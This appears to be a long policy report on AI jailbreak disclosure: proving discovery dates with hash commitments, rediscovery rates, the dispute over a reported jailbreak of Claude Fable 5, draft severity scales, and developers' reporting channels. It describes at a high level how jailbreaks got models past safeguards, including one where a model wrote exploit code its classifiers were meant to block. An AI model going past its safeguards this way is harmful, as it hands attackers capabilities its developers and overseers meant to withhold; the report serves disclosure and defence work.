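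When nothing was public, a statement like Barton-Cooper's is only as reliable as the records behind it. The date on a file on one's own computer is easy to change. An email is better evidence because the recipient has a copy. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes an email that Barton-Cooper sent to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in October 2025. It reported a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of harmful answers, and received only an automated reply. If it concerned the same template, the email would support a date of October rather than September, which is still before GPT-5.2 came out.

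Barton-Cooper also has little to gain from the claim, having said that the template contains no new technique. The point of mentioning Pliny was that a framing several people find independently is probably a natural weakness that developers should fix. That argument depends more on whether the two found it independently than on who found it first. The evidence that they did is fairly good, since Barton-Cooper never published the template for Pliny to copy and, if the September date is right, could not have copied Pliny's post. They may still have read the same earlier work.

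### Proving a date with a hash commitment

A finder who wants to prove a date without publishing the jailbreak can use a hash commitment. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. The procedure has five steps:

1. The finder writes the finding, *m*, in a file, with the prompt, the models tested, the results and the finder's name.
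2. The finder generates a long random value, *s*, of perhaps 256 bits.
3. The finder joins the two and computes the digest, *c* = H(*s* ‖ *m*), where H is a hash function such as SHA-3-512.
4. The finder posts *c* somewhere that gives it a trustworthy date, and keeps *s* and *m* exactly as they are.
5. Later, the finder reveals *s* and *m*, and anyone can recompute the digest and check that it matches.

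The commitment must be binding, meaning the finder cannot swap in a different finding later. That would require two inputs with the same digest, and for a 512-bit digest a brute-force search would take about 2^256 attempts. The commitment must also be hiding, meaning nobody can learn the finding from the digest.

The random value provides the second property. Without it, anyone who guessed the text could hash the guess and see whether the digests matched. Jailbreaks built from known parts are vulnerable to this. An ordinary computer could hash every valid combination of FAR.AI's components, more than a hundred million texts, within hours. With a 256-bit random value, an attacker would have to guess that value too, which is infeasible.

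Anthropic already uses hashes in this way for flaws that its models find in other people's software. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview, it published hashes of many unpatched flaws and promised to release the details after they were fixed. By 2 November 2026, its public ledger (Anthropic, 2026) held 7,349 SHA-3-512 digests. Each entry starts with only a digest and a date, and the affected project's name appears when the disclosure window closes. Withdrawn entries keep their digest and are marked as withdrawn. This rule is sensible because without it, someone could commit to hundreds of guesses and later mention only the correct ones.

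The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the digests. Anthropic takes them from its own records, and says a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the digest. An outsider who wants proof needs a copy of the page that somebody else saved at the time.

Even a perfectly dated commitment proves only that whoever posted it had the text by then. It doesn't show that the attack worked, and the developer may have changed the model before the text is revealed, so that nobody can test it. It also doesn't show that the attack was new. A digest of Barton-Cooper's template from September 2025 would have been a valid commitment, even though all the techniques in it were already in the literature. Finally, it doesn't show that the poster found the attack independently, since someone can copy a prompt from a private chat and commit to it a minute later.

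The fifth step is also harder for jailbreaks. A software flaw is much less dangerous to describe once users have installed the patch, but fixes for jailbreaks are partial, and a finder may never want to reveal the text. Barton-Cooper does not intend to publish the template, and Pliny withheld a technique in July 2026. Such a finder could open the commitment privately to a coordinator or a government institute, which would confirm the match. The finder could also commit to the summary and the prompt separately and reveal only the summary, though that proves less.

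### How often two people find the same flaw

How much disputes over priority matter depends on how often two people find the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happens in ordinary software, and their estimates differed widely.

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from a private group's collection covering 2002 to 2016. They divided the period into intervals and calculated the share of the stock that outsiders had found and disclosed by the end of each, removing those exploits before the next. The median share was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the full 14 years, outsiders found and disclosed about 40% of the exploits.

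Herr and colleagues examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the records of four open-source projects and found that at least two different parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 3.5% for OpenSSL, whose records omit the second finder of Heartbleed. In the first version, before these figures were corrected, the rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher, partly because some of the Chrome "duplicates" were one person reporting twice or Google's automated testing system finding the same flaw again.

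Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Ablon and Bogart asked how often flaws known to one secretive group turned up in public. They suggest that such groups look for different flaws than public bug hunters do, and use different techniques. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to its maker, including pairs who had used the same testing tool. Both methods miss people who find a flaw and say nothing, so both probably give rates that are too low.

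RAND's figure of 5.76% a year also looks low beside another result in the same report. Assuming a constant risk, Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit survives 6.9 years on average before outsiders disclose its flaw. That implies a yearly rate of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13%, which is more than twice as high and close to the rate that Herr and colleagues found. The two RAND calculations cover different sets of exploits, as the survival estimate uses only 127 and leaves out those whose flaw disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat 6% a year as a firm estimate.

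### Rediscovery during a 90-day embargo

Researchers typically give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. If *r* is the chance that someone else finds the flaw within a year, the chance that nobody else does is 1 − *r*. If the risk is the same every day, the chance that nobody else finds it within 90 days is (1 − *r*)^(90/365), so the chance of rediscovery in that time is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(90/365).

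| Flaws | Rediscovered within a year | Formula's estimate for 90 days | Measured at 90 days or three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, private exploits | 5.76% | 1.5% | 0.87% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.2% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

For Chrome and Android, the formula gives less than a third of the measured rate. The risk of rediscovery was far from constant, and more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Some of this clustering is an artefact, because rediscoveries go unreported once a patch is out. But an embargo covers those early weeks, so the measured rates are a better guide than the formula for flaws that outsiders report to a company. At the Android rate, somebody else will report about one in five flaws before a 90-day embargo ends.

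These rates may be out of date. Herr and colleagues point out that a widely available tool makes two parties more likely to find the same flaw, and AI models have since become such a tool. By November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws that its models found across 680 open-source projects, and it says that some of its confirmed finds had already been reported.

### Why jailbreaks may be rediscovered more often

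Nobody seems to have measured a comparable rate for jailbreaks, so the claim that it is higher is an inference. The convergence of Barton-Cooper and Pliny is a single example, so it can't show how often this happens.

The best reason to expect a higher rate is that finders draw on the same published techniques. They also need no source code and often little time, as in Barton-Cooper's case. Even some random combinations of known components broke Grok 4.5, and people who test a model like that will keep finding ways through the same weaknesses. Finders also tend to start at the same time, when a developer releases a new model, as SPLX and NeuralTrust did with GPT-5. Because fixes are partial, others may still find the same jailbreak long after the first report.

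Duplicate discoveries should be much rarer for well-defended models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model varies more than a hundredfold across the four it covers. Software shows a similar but weaker pattern. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

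Any figure for how often jailbreaks are rediscovered would depend heavily on what counts as the same jailbreak. Two people choosing from FAR.AI's list of components will almost never write the same prompt, but they will very often use the same component. If a developer closes reports as duplicates whenever they share a technique, it will record a high rate of rediscovery and recognise few first finders. If it compares wording instead, it will record hardly any duplicates and may pay many times for the same weakness.

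## How severity is graded, and the Fable 5 dispute

A developer that receives a jailbreak report has to judge how severe the jailbreak is before deciding how fast to respond and whom to warn. In June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to grade severity, and a disagreement over one finding took Anthropic's newest models offline for more than two weeks.

### The suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday evening Amazon called senior officials in the Trump administration about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers the Claude models through its cloud business, AWS.

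Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Late that afternoon the government sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

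By 15 June about 100 cybersecurity leaders had called on the government to reverse the ban. They argued that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model, as Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

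### Three accounts of the same finding

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort.

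People close to Anthropic remember the Friday differently. They say the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, without explaining what the threat was. The accounts are compatible if officials spent the morning discussing a jailbreak and mentioned national security only at 1 p.m. But they leave it unclear whether Anthropic had a realistic chance to fix the problem before the letter arrived.

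Amazon has said the least. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Nolan could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the government's request. The closest thing to a public position is *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by AWS security chief Amy Herzog on the eve of the model's return. Herzog wrote that everyone involved agreed that the safeguards' most important goal was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". Herzog also praised Anthropic's transparency but did not describe or grade the finding.

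In its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak and said the government had supplied only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had watched a demonstration that turned up a few minor flaws, all of them already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

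The company mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers no capability that weaker models didn't already offer. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and that all eight models it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

This is the best published evidence about the finding, although it comes from Anthropic, which has the most to lose. Anyone with Amazon's report could check it, because the other models are public. But Anthropic did not explain how much it told the weaker models, and a flaw is much easier to find when you know which file to look in.

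The comparison also doesn't quite address what seems to have worried the government. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, the danger was what the underlying model could do once someone got past the safeguards, and the flaws in Amazon's report were only a sample of that. Even if weaker models can match the sample, they may not match everything the technique could obtain. Finding out would require trying the technique on much harder targets. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test.

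Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, is the only named outsider to have given Axios an assessment of the report. She said that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Her assessment deserves some weight because she works in the field and has no obvious stake in Fable 5. However, she received the report from Anthropic, and her comments about what the researchers did with the technique do not address the government's worry about its potential.

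### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

If Amazon's researchers simply asked for ordinary defensive help and got it, they had not jailbroken anything, and Moussouris comes close to saying so.

The answer depends on what Fable 5 was supposed to refuse. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The classifiers should block the first two groups, and they also block many requests in the third as part of the safety margin. Finding a software flaw is low-risk dual use if other widely available models could easily find the same flaw, and high-risk otherwise.

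By that test, and if Anthropic's comparison is right, the flaws in Amazon's report were low-risk. The exploit code is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, yet it described the whole finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". The demonstration was probably trivial, given that Haiku 4.5 could write it, but going by the company's own list, the safeguards probably should have stopped it. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as a "minor jailbreak", which seems a fair description of what anyone has shown in public, though "not a jailbreak" goes a little too far.

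The list also means that someone who gets Fable 5 to find a flaw cannot tell whether the model should have refused until somebody has tried the same task on competing models.

According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. If true, this would be the most important fact in the dispute, but it was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject. The number of jailbreaks is also uncertain. CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The five companies that phoned officials may have had their own findings, or they may only have been passing on concern about Amazon's.

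Anthropic trained its new classifier to block the reported technique while maintaining that the technique was not dangerous. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. The fix therefore does little to stop an attacker from finding those flaws, and its value is in blocking whatever else Fable 5 could have done. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that the fix also adds refusals to a model that users had already found too restrictive.

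The government's testing body, CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the reason for the suspension is unclear, unless officials had changed their minds about the finding.

### How the draft scale works

In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos models for defensive work. The scale was based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CJS has five levels, from informational (CJS-0) through low, medium and high to critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

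Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including scanners, public exploit kits and other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good answers.
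- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack, for someone who already has the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique in the first place.

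Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. The first concerns expertise in hacking, and the second concerns skill at prompting language models. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain but low on ease of weaponization if it produces work that impresses professional hackers but needs days of patient prompting first.

Write the four scores as *G*, *B*, *W* and *D*. The calculation is then:

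1. If *G* = 0, the finding is CJS-0 and the scoring stops.
2. Otherwise, the grader adds the scores, *S* = *G* + *B* + *W* + *D*, and looks up the level for that total in a table.
3. The grader may raise this initial level but may not lower it.

The danger of a jailbreak is closer to a product than a sum, since it depends on what each attack gains multiplied by the number of attacks. Adding the scores can reflect this if the scale is logarithmic, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit". If every point stood for a threefold increase in danger, a jailbreak with scores of 2 and 1 on two axes would be 3² × 3 = 27 times as dangerous as one with zeros on both. Anthropic does not claim that its points are this regular, but the total is meaningful only if something like this is roughly true.

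The zero rule fits the same reading. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools does no extra harm however many people use it, so its product is zero. A zero on any other axis is only the lowest score, because a technique that works on a single vulnerability can still be dangerous if that vulnerability is severe enough.

The problem is that a finding's grade can jump when *G* goes from 0 to 1. Anthropic officials told the administration that Amazon's technique was relatively simple and could be achieved with other models. If other models could achieve the same thing, the capability gain would be zero and the finding would be CJS-0. But a simple technique is easy to use and easy to find, so it scores high on two of the other axes, and a request to read a codebase and fix its flaws might well work on many codebases too. If a grader decided that Fable 5 had been even slightly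 better than its rivals at this work, *G* would be 1, all the other points would count, and the finding could land well up the scale. Under the draft, the June dispute would therefore have centred on whether the gain was exactly zero. That is some progress, because people can test it, but a great deal would depend on one comparison.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a level. One is a single output serious enough to require a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The others are the lack of any near-term fix and the possibility of combining the jailbreak with other unresolved findings. There are no permitted reasons to lower a level. This makes sense for a scale that developers apply to themselves, since a developer under pressure will usually want a lower level, but it doesn't stop a developer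 from choosing low scores at the start.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a very widely used Java logging library. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large and so would the severity. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing today would be graded CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so an attacker would gain nothing and *G* would be 0.

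This seems right as a measure of present danger, but it makes the grade depend on the date of the assessment. Other models keep improving, so a jailbreak that looks serious when reported may offer no gain over them six months later, even if the developer has done nothing about it. The ban on lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because it applies to a grader's discretion, and a fresh assessment would start from a new baseline. A finder would want the developer to grade the report on the day it arrived. Anthropic's draft says only that graders measure the gain against the tools available at the time of assessment.

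The baseline also depends on other companies' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of Fable 5's rivals were cheap to jailbreak in FAR.AI's audit. If anyone can get hacking help from those models, the same help from Fable 5 is a smaller gain, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 gets a lower grade. It is unclear whether a grader should count help that a rival model gives only after being jailbroken. Anthropic did not need to count such help in June, since it said that the other models found the flaws without any bypass. But if every developer grades its own failures against everyone else's, each can truthfully report that a jailbreak of its model adds little, even though attackers have several models to choose from.

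### Publication can raise the grade

The fourth axis has a direct bearing on disclosure. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability. One that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. When the finder publishes, *D* goes from its minimum to its maximum, and if the new total crosses a boundary in the table, the severity level rises. Neither the model nor the technique has changed. (If the capability gain is zero, publication makes no difference, because the scoring stopped before it reached *D*.)

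This is a reasonable way to describe risk, because more people can misuse a published jailbreak than a secret one. But it could work badly as a guide to how fast a developer should act. If a finder reports privately, as coordinated disclosure requires, the report gets a lower grade because the jailbreak is still secret, and a developer that handles reports in order of severity will get to it later. If the finder loses patience and publishes, the grade goes up when it is too late to fix the flaw quietly. This gives finders who want a quick response a reason to publish.

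Other people may also have already found a confidential technique, and the previous section gave reasons to expect this for jailbreaks that use familiar components. Anthropic's draft partly accounts for this by giving the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. But the rule is contradictory when a trusted reporter holds an easy technique, because one part gives it the full score and another gives it 0. Amazon's finding was such a case if it was as simple as Anthropic says.

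One remedy would be to grade each report twice, once for its current severity and once as if the technique were public. The second grade would show the developer how serious the jailbreak would be if it became public before a fix, and the finder could not change that grade by publishing. CVSS already does something similar by keeping the base score, which describes the flaw itself, separate from an adjustment for whether exploit code is available.

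### The CNAS axes and a government process

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The proposal also has four axes, but they don't exactly match the CJS axes.

| What the grader wants to know | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker get? | Capability gain, compared with existing tools | Unlocks, from content already available elsewhere to severe harms otherwise out of reach |
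| For how many requests does it work? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, from a single prompt to many prompts in several domains |
| How long does it hold? | No separate axis | Depth, from one exchange to long autonomous tasks |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Who can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion, from a single sophisticated team to an openly published prompt |

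The main addition is depth. A jailbreak that obtains one forbidden answer is less useful to an attacker than one that keeps a model working on an intrusion for hours. CNAS cites a case from Fable 5's launch documents, in which the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic still maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably did not count this one as universal. The extension would have raised the grade on the CNAS axes even if the jailbreak covered no additional kinds of request. A grader using CJS might count the extension indirectly, as a larger capability gain or an easier path to a working attack, but could easily miss it.

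Universality is also a wider measure than breadth, because CJS covers only cybersecurity. A jailbreak that works equally well for hacking and biological weapons scores no higher than one that works only for hacking, and a jailbreak that works only for biology gets no grade.

CNAS has finer steps for diffusion than for discoverability. It distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing the prompt itself. Both raise the severity, but a finder who publishes only the technique raises it less.

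CJS produces a number, while CNAS describes the low and high ends of each axis without points, a formula or a rule for zero gain. Two graders using CNAS could therefore agree on all four descriptions and still disagree about the overall severity. The CNAS list is better thought of as an agenda for expert discussion, which fits CNAS's intended use.

That use is a standing government process, which CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would run. The agencies would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, try it on models across the industry and assess its severity. They would then share the information within government and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The response would depend on the grade and could range from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public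 access.

Most of this would have helped in June. A public agency would have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before the government acted. Instead, Anthropic did the comparison itself and published the details after the suspension. The weakest part of the proposal is the word "authorise", because many finders are academics, hobbyists or foreigners, and CNAS does not explain why they would wait for an American agency's permission to publish. A developer might hesitate too. After the suspension, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

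### Who should do the grading

The obvious objection to CJS is that the companies writing it make the models it will grade. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software vendors maintaining their own scoring system for vulnerabilities, and favors moving the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP already has a draft, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which covers jailbreaks and other flaws. The writer is a founding member of that project and admits bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented among its founding members, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

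Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers before release and knows whom to contact. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the developers still contest the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and do not promise to act. Testers have some interest in having their findings taken seriously, and developers have an interest in playing them down. But an unknown finder is unlikely to get a better response than a group as well connected as FAR.AI.

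These are separate problems, because a developer could still apply a neutral body's perfect scale in its own favor. In CJS, it could do so by rating capability gain as zero, which ends the scoring.

Developers nonetheless have a reasonable case for doing at least the first grading. They receive the reports, and a serious one needs an answer within hours. Anthropic has set up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock, including a new programme for cyber jailbreaks on the bounty platform HackerOne, and has promised to start on temporary fixes as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak. Developers also know what their safeguards are supposed to block, which outsiders often have to guess, and they have records in which to look for signs that somebody has already used a technique. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

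The government was not a clearly neutral judge in June either. It was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms for military use of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected with the suspension. The government also published no criteria that others could use to check its judgement. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were always grounds for recalling a model, nearly all new releases would stop. That is probably an exaggeration, because officials said they were worried only about models at the level of Mythos. But without written criteria, no other developer could be sure whether its own models might be recalled.

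A sensible arrangement would have the developer grade a jailbreak first and someone else check the grade. Outsiders can test some of the scores fairly well. Anyone who has the report can run the same tasks on other models to see whether the capability gain is really zero. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to find a working jailbreak at random come close to a direct measure of discoverability before publication. Breadth is harder to check because doing so requires the technique itself and a large set of requests. For any of these checks, the developer or the finder has to share the report with someone independent. Anthropic shared the report with Moussouris, but it chose that reader itself.

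Resilient Cyber raises another problem, which doesn't depend on who does the grading. CVSS scores describe how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected system does. The US government's cybersecurity agency used those scores for years to set deadlines for repairs, then replaced them with a decision procedure that takes both factors into account. CJS has the same problem as CVSS. A technique could get the same score whether it jailbreaks a customer service chatbot or an agent with access to a company's live systems, even though the jailbroken agent is much more dangerous.

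The CJS axes also don't cover actual misuse. When Anthropic first outlined the framework on 30 June, its example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that someone was using to attack power grids or banks. Under the July draft, a grader could account for such use only by exercising discretion to raise the level. This omission is serious because the rumoured Chinese use of Amazon's technique, if real, would have justified an urgent response whatever the total on the four axes.

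### Developments since July

No revised version of CJS seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and no other developer seems to have announced that it uses CJS to grade jailbreaks. The AWS post, from the company that started the dispute, welcomed the framework as a "first structure" for rating and responding to such reports but stopped short of adopting it.

Work on grading severity may have moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In November it proposed its own rating system in the style of CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, lists the system's criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three CJS axes. A scale with only those three would keep a finder's decision to publish from changing the grade, but it would also leave out whether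 attackers already have the technique.

The industry would be more likely to adopt a system from the Forum than one company's draft, so there would be less risk of each developer inventing its own levels. The system would do less to address self-grading, because the Forum's members are the developers.

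## Where a jailbreak can be reported, and on what terms

Where to report a jailbreak depends on the developer, the subject of the harmful answers and sometimes the model. Each reporting channel has its own terms, and a finder who uses one may give up the right to publish or to warn anyone else.

### The channels in late 2026

The table compares the main channels. "No rule given" means that the developer's description of the channel leaves the point open.

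| Channel | Scope | Who may report | Confidentiality | Right to publish | Right to tell other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public form | Universal jailbreaks about biological threats | Anyone | No rule given | No rule given | No rule given |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks about biological threats that beat its classifiers | Accepted applicants | NDA, which also covers fixed jailbreaks | Only with Anthropic's consent | Only with consent, on a literal reading |
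| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No NDA | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks about biological threats | Accepted applicants | NDA covering prompts, answers, findings and messages | Not under the NDA | Unclear |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Other safety and abuse problems, with jailbreaks only by exception | Anyone | No rule given | No rule given | No rule given |
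| Google, in-product feedback | Single harmful answers (the AI bounty excludes jailbreaks) | Any user | No rule given | No rule given | No rule given |
| SpaceXAI, safety email address | Model issues of any kind (the bounty excludes them) | Anyone | No rule given | No rule given | No rule given |
| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic has the most channels. Anyone can use its public form, but the bounty described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is open only to people whose applications the company has accepted. They receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model, with its current classifiers. Anthropic grades their reports against an internal rubric, at its "sole criteria and discretion".

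Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme has much looser terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it requires no NDA and explicitly lets finders report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, though it pays nothing. They think Anthropic is more open about cyber than about biology because it came under outside pressure over cyber, not because the risks differ in severity. The timing supports this, since Anthropic announced the programme soon after the government lifted its suspension of Fable 5. Custom may also have played a part, as security researchers have expected coordinated disclosure for decades and many would probably have ignored a stricter programme.

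Some jailbreaks fit none of the three channels, such as one that gets a Claude model other than Fable 5 to help with hacking, or any Claude model to explain how to make a chemical weapon. (Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two companies' bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own descriptions mention only biology.) Anthropic accepts jailbreaks outside these channels by email, though it gives two addresses. One is in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, and the other is in the bug bounty policy it posted on HackerOne in May 2026. In both policies, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the scope but invites people to send them in.

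OpenAI also handles biology separately. In July, after running campaigns for particular models, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required testers to find one prompt that would get answers to all five of the company's biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The ongoing programme covers frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward. OpenAI promised to tell researchers in the programme about later changes of scope, but that doesn't help outsiders find out whether the newest model is covered.

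OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty to the public in March. It covers, for example, prompt injections that hijack another person's AI agent in at least half of attempts. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A universal jailbreak for hacking could lead directly to user harm but lack such steps, because more general jailbreaks are less likely to have one discrete fix. OpenAI's examples of out-of-scope jailbreaks are trivial (making a model swear, or getting it to repeat facts that anyone could find with a search engine), so it is unclear whether a serious jailbreak outside biology would qualify.

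*OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI announced a security sprint with outside researchers and higher rewards for exceptional critical flaws. Higher rewards don't by themselves make jailbreaks eligible for a bounty.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They say Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI explicitly exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have, which cover problems such as stolen data and broken logins. Microsoft also has a bounty for AI flaws, which Longpre and colleagues list beside Google's, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim implies that it isn't a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, looked at disclosure and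 bounties in its Summer 2026 index. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The grade evidently depends on much besides accepting jailbreak reports, since Google DeepMind got the same one as two companies that accept them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further, saying that people outside the bounty programs have nowhere safe to send a jailbreak concerning weapons of mass destruction. They overlook Anthropic's public form, which accepts biology jailbreaks without an application. Their claim is closer to the truth for OpenAI.

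### Why Google keeps jailbreaks out of its bounty

Google launched a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The company argued that a bounty is the wrong format for problems with a model's content and asked people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products.

Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* explains why the company takes jailbreak reports through feedback buttons rather than a bounty. The buttons record details that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem, such as the user's context and the model version. Fixing it then requires long-term safety training of the whole model, so there is no quick patch for a bounty to reward.

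A bounty programme has to be able to classify the impact of jailbreaks and recognise duplicates before it can pay for them. In an earlier post, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other excluded flaws, partly to work out how to do this. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which the 2025 programme replaced, also excluded harmful results that people could already get with other tools. The draft CJS scale treats jailbreaks with no capability gain in much the same way.

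Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fixes need not take long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The classifier that Anthropic trained within weeks of Amazon's report supports their argument, although it left the underlying model as willing to answer as before. Google may be right that a thorough fix takes long-term training, but that is no reason to reject a report that would allow a quick, partial fix.

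They also tried the feedback tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. On a separate form for legal complaints, users are asked to explain why the content is unlawful in their country, and Google warns that a complaint may lead to no action. Neither tool has a place to describe a jailbreak method.

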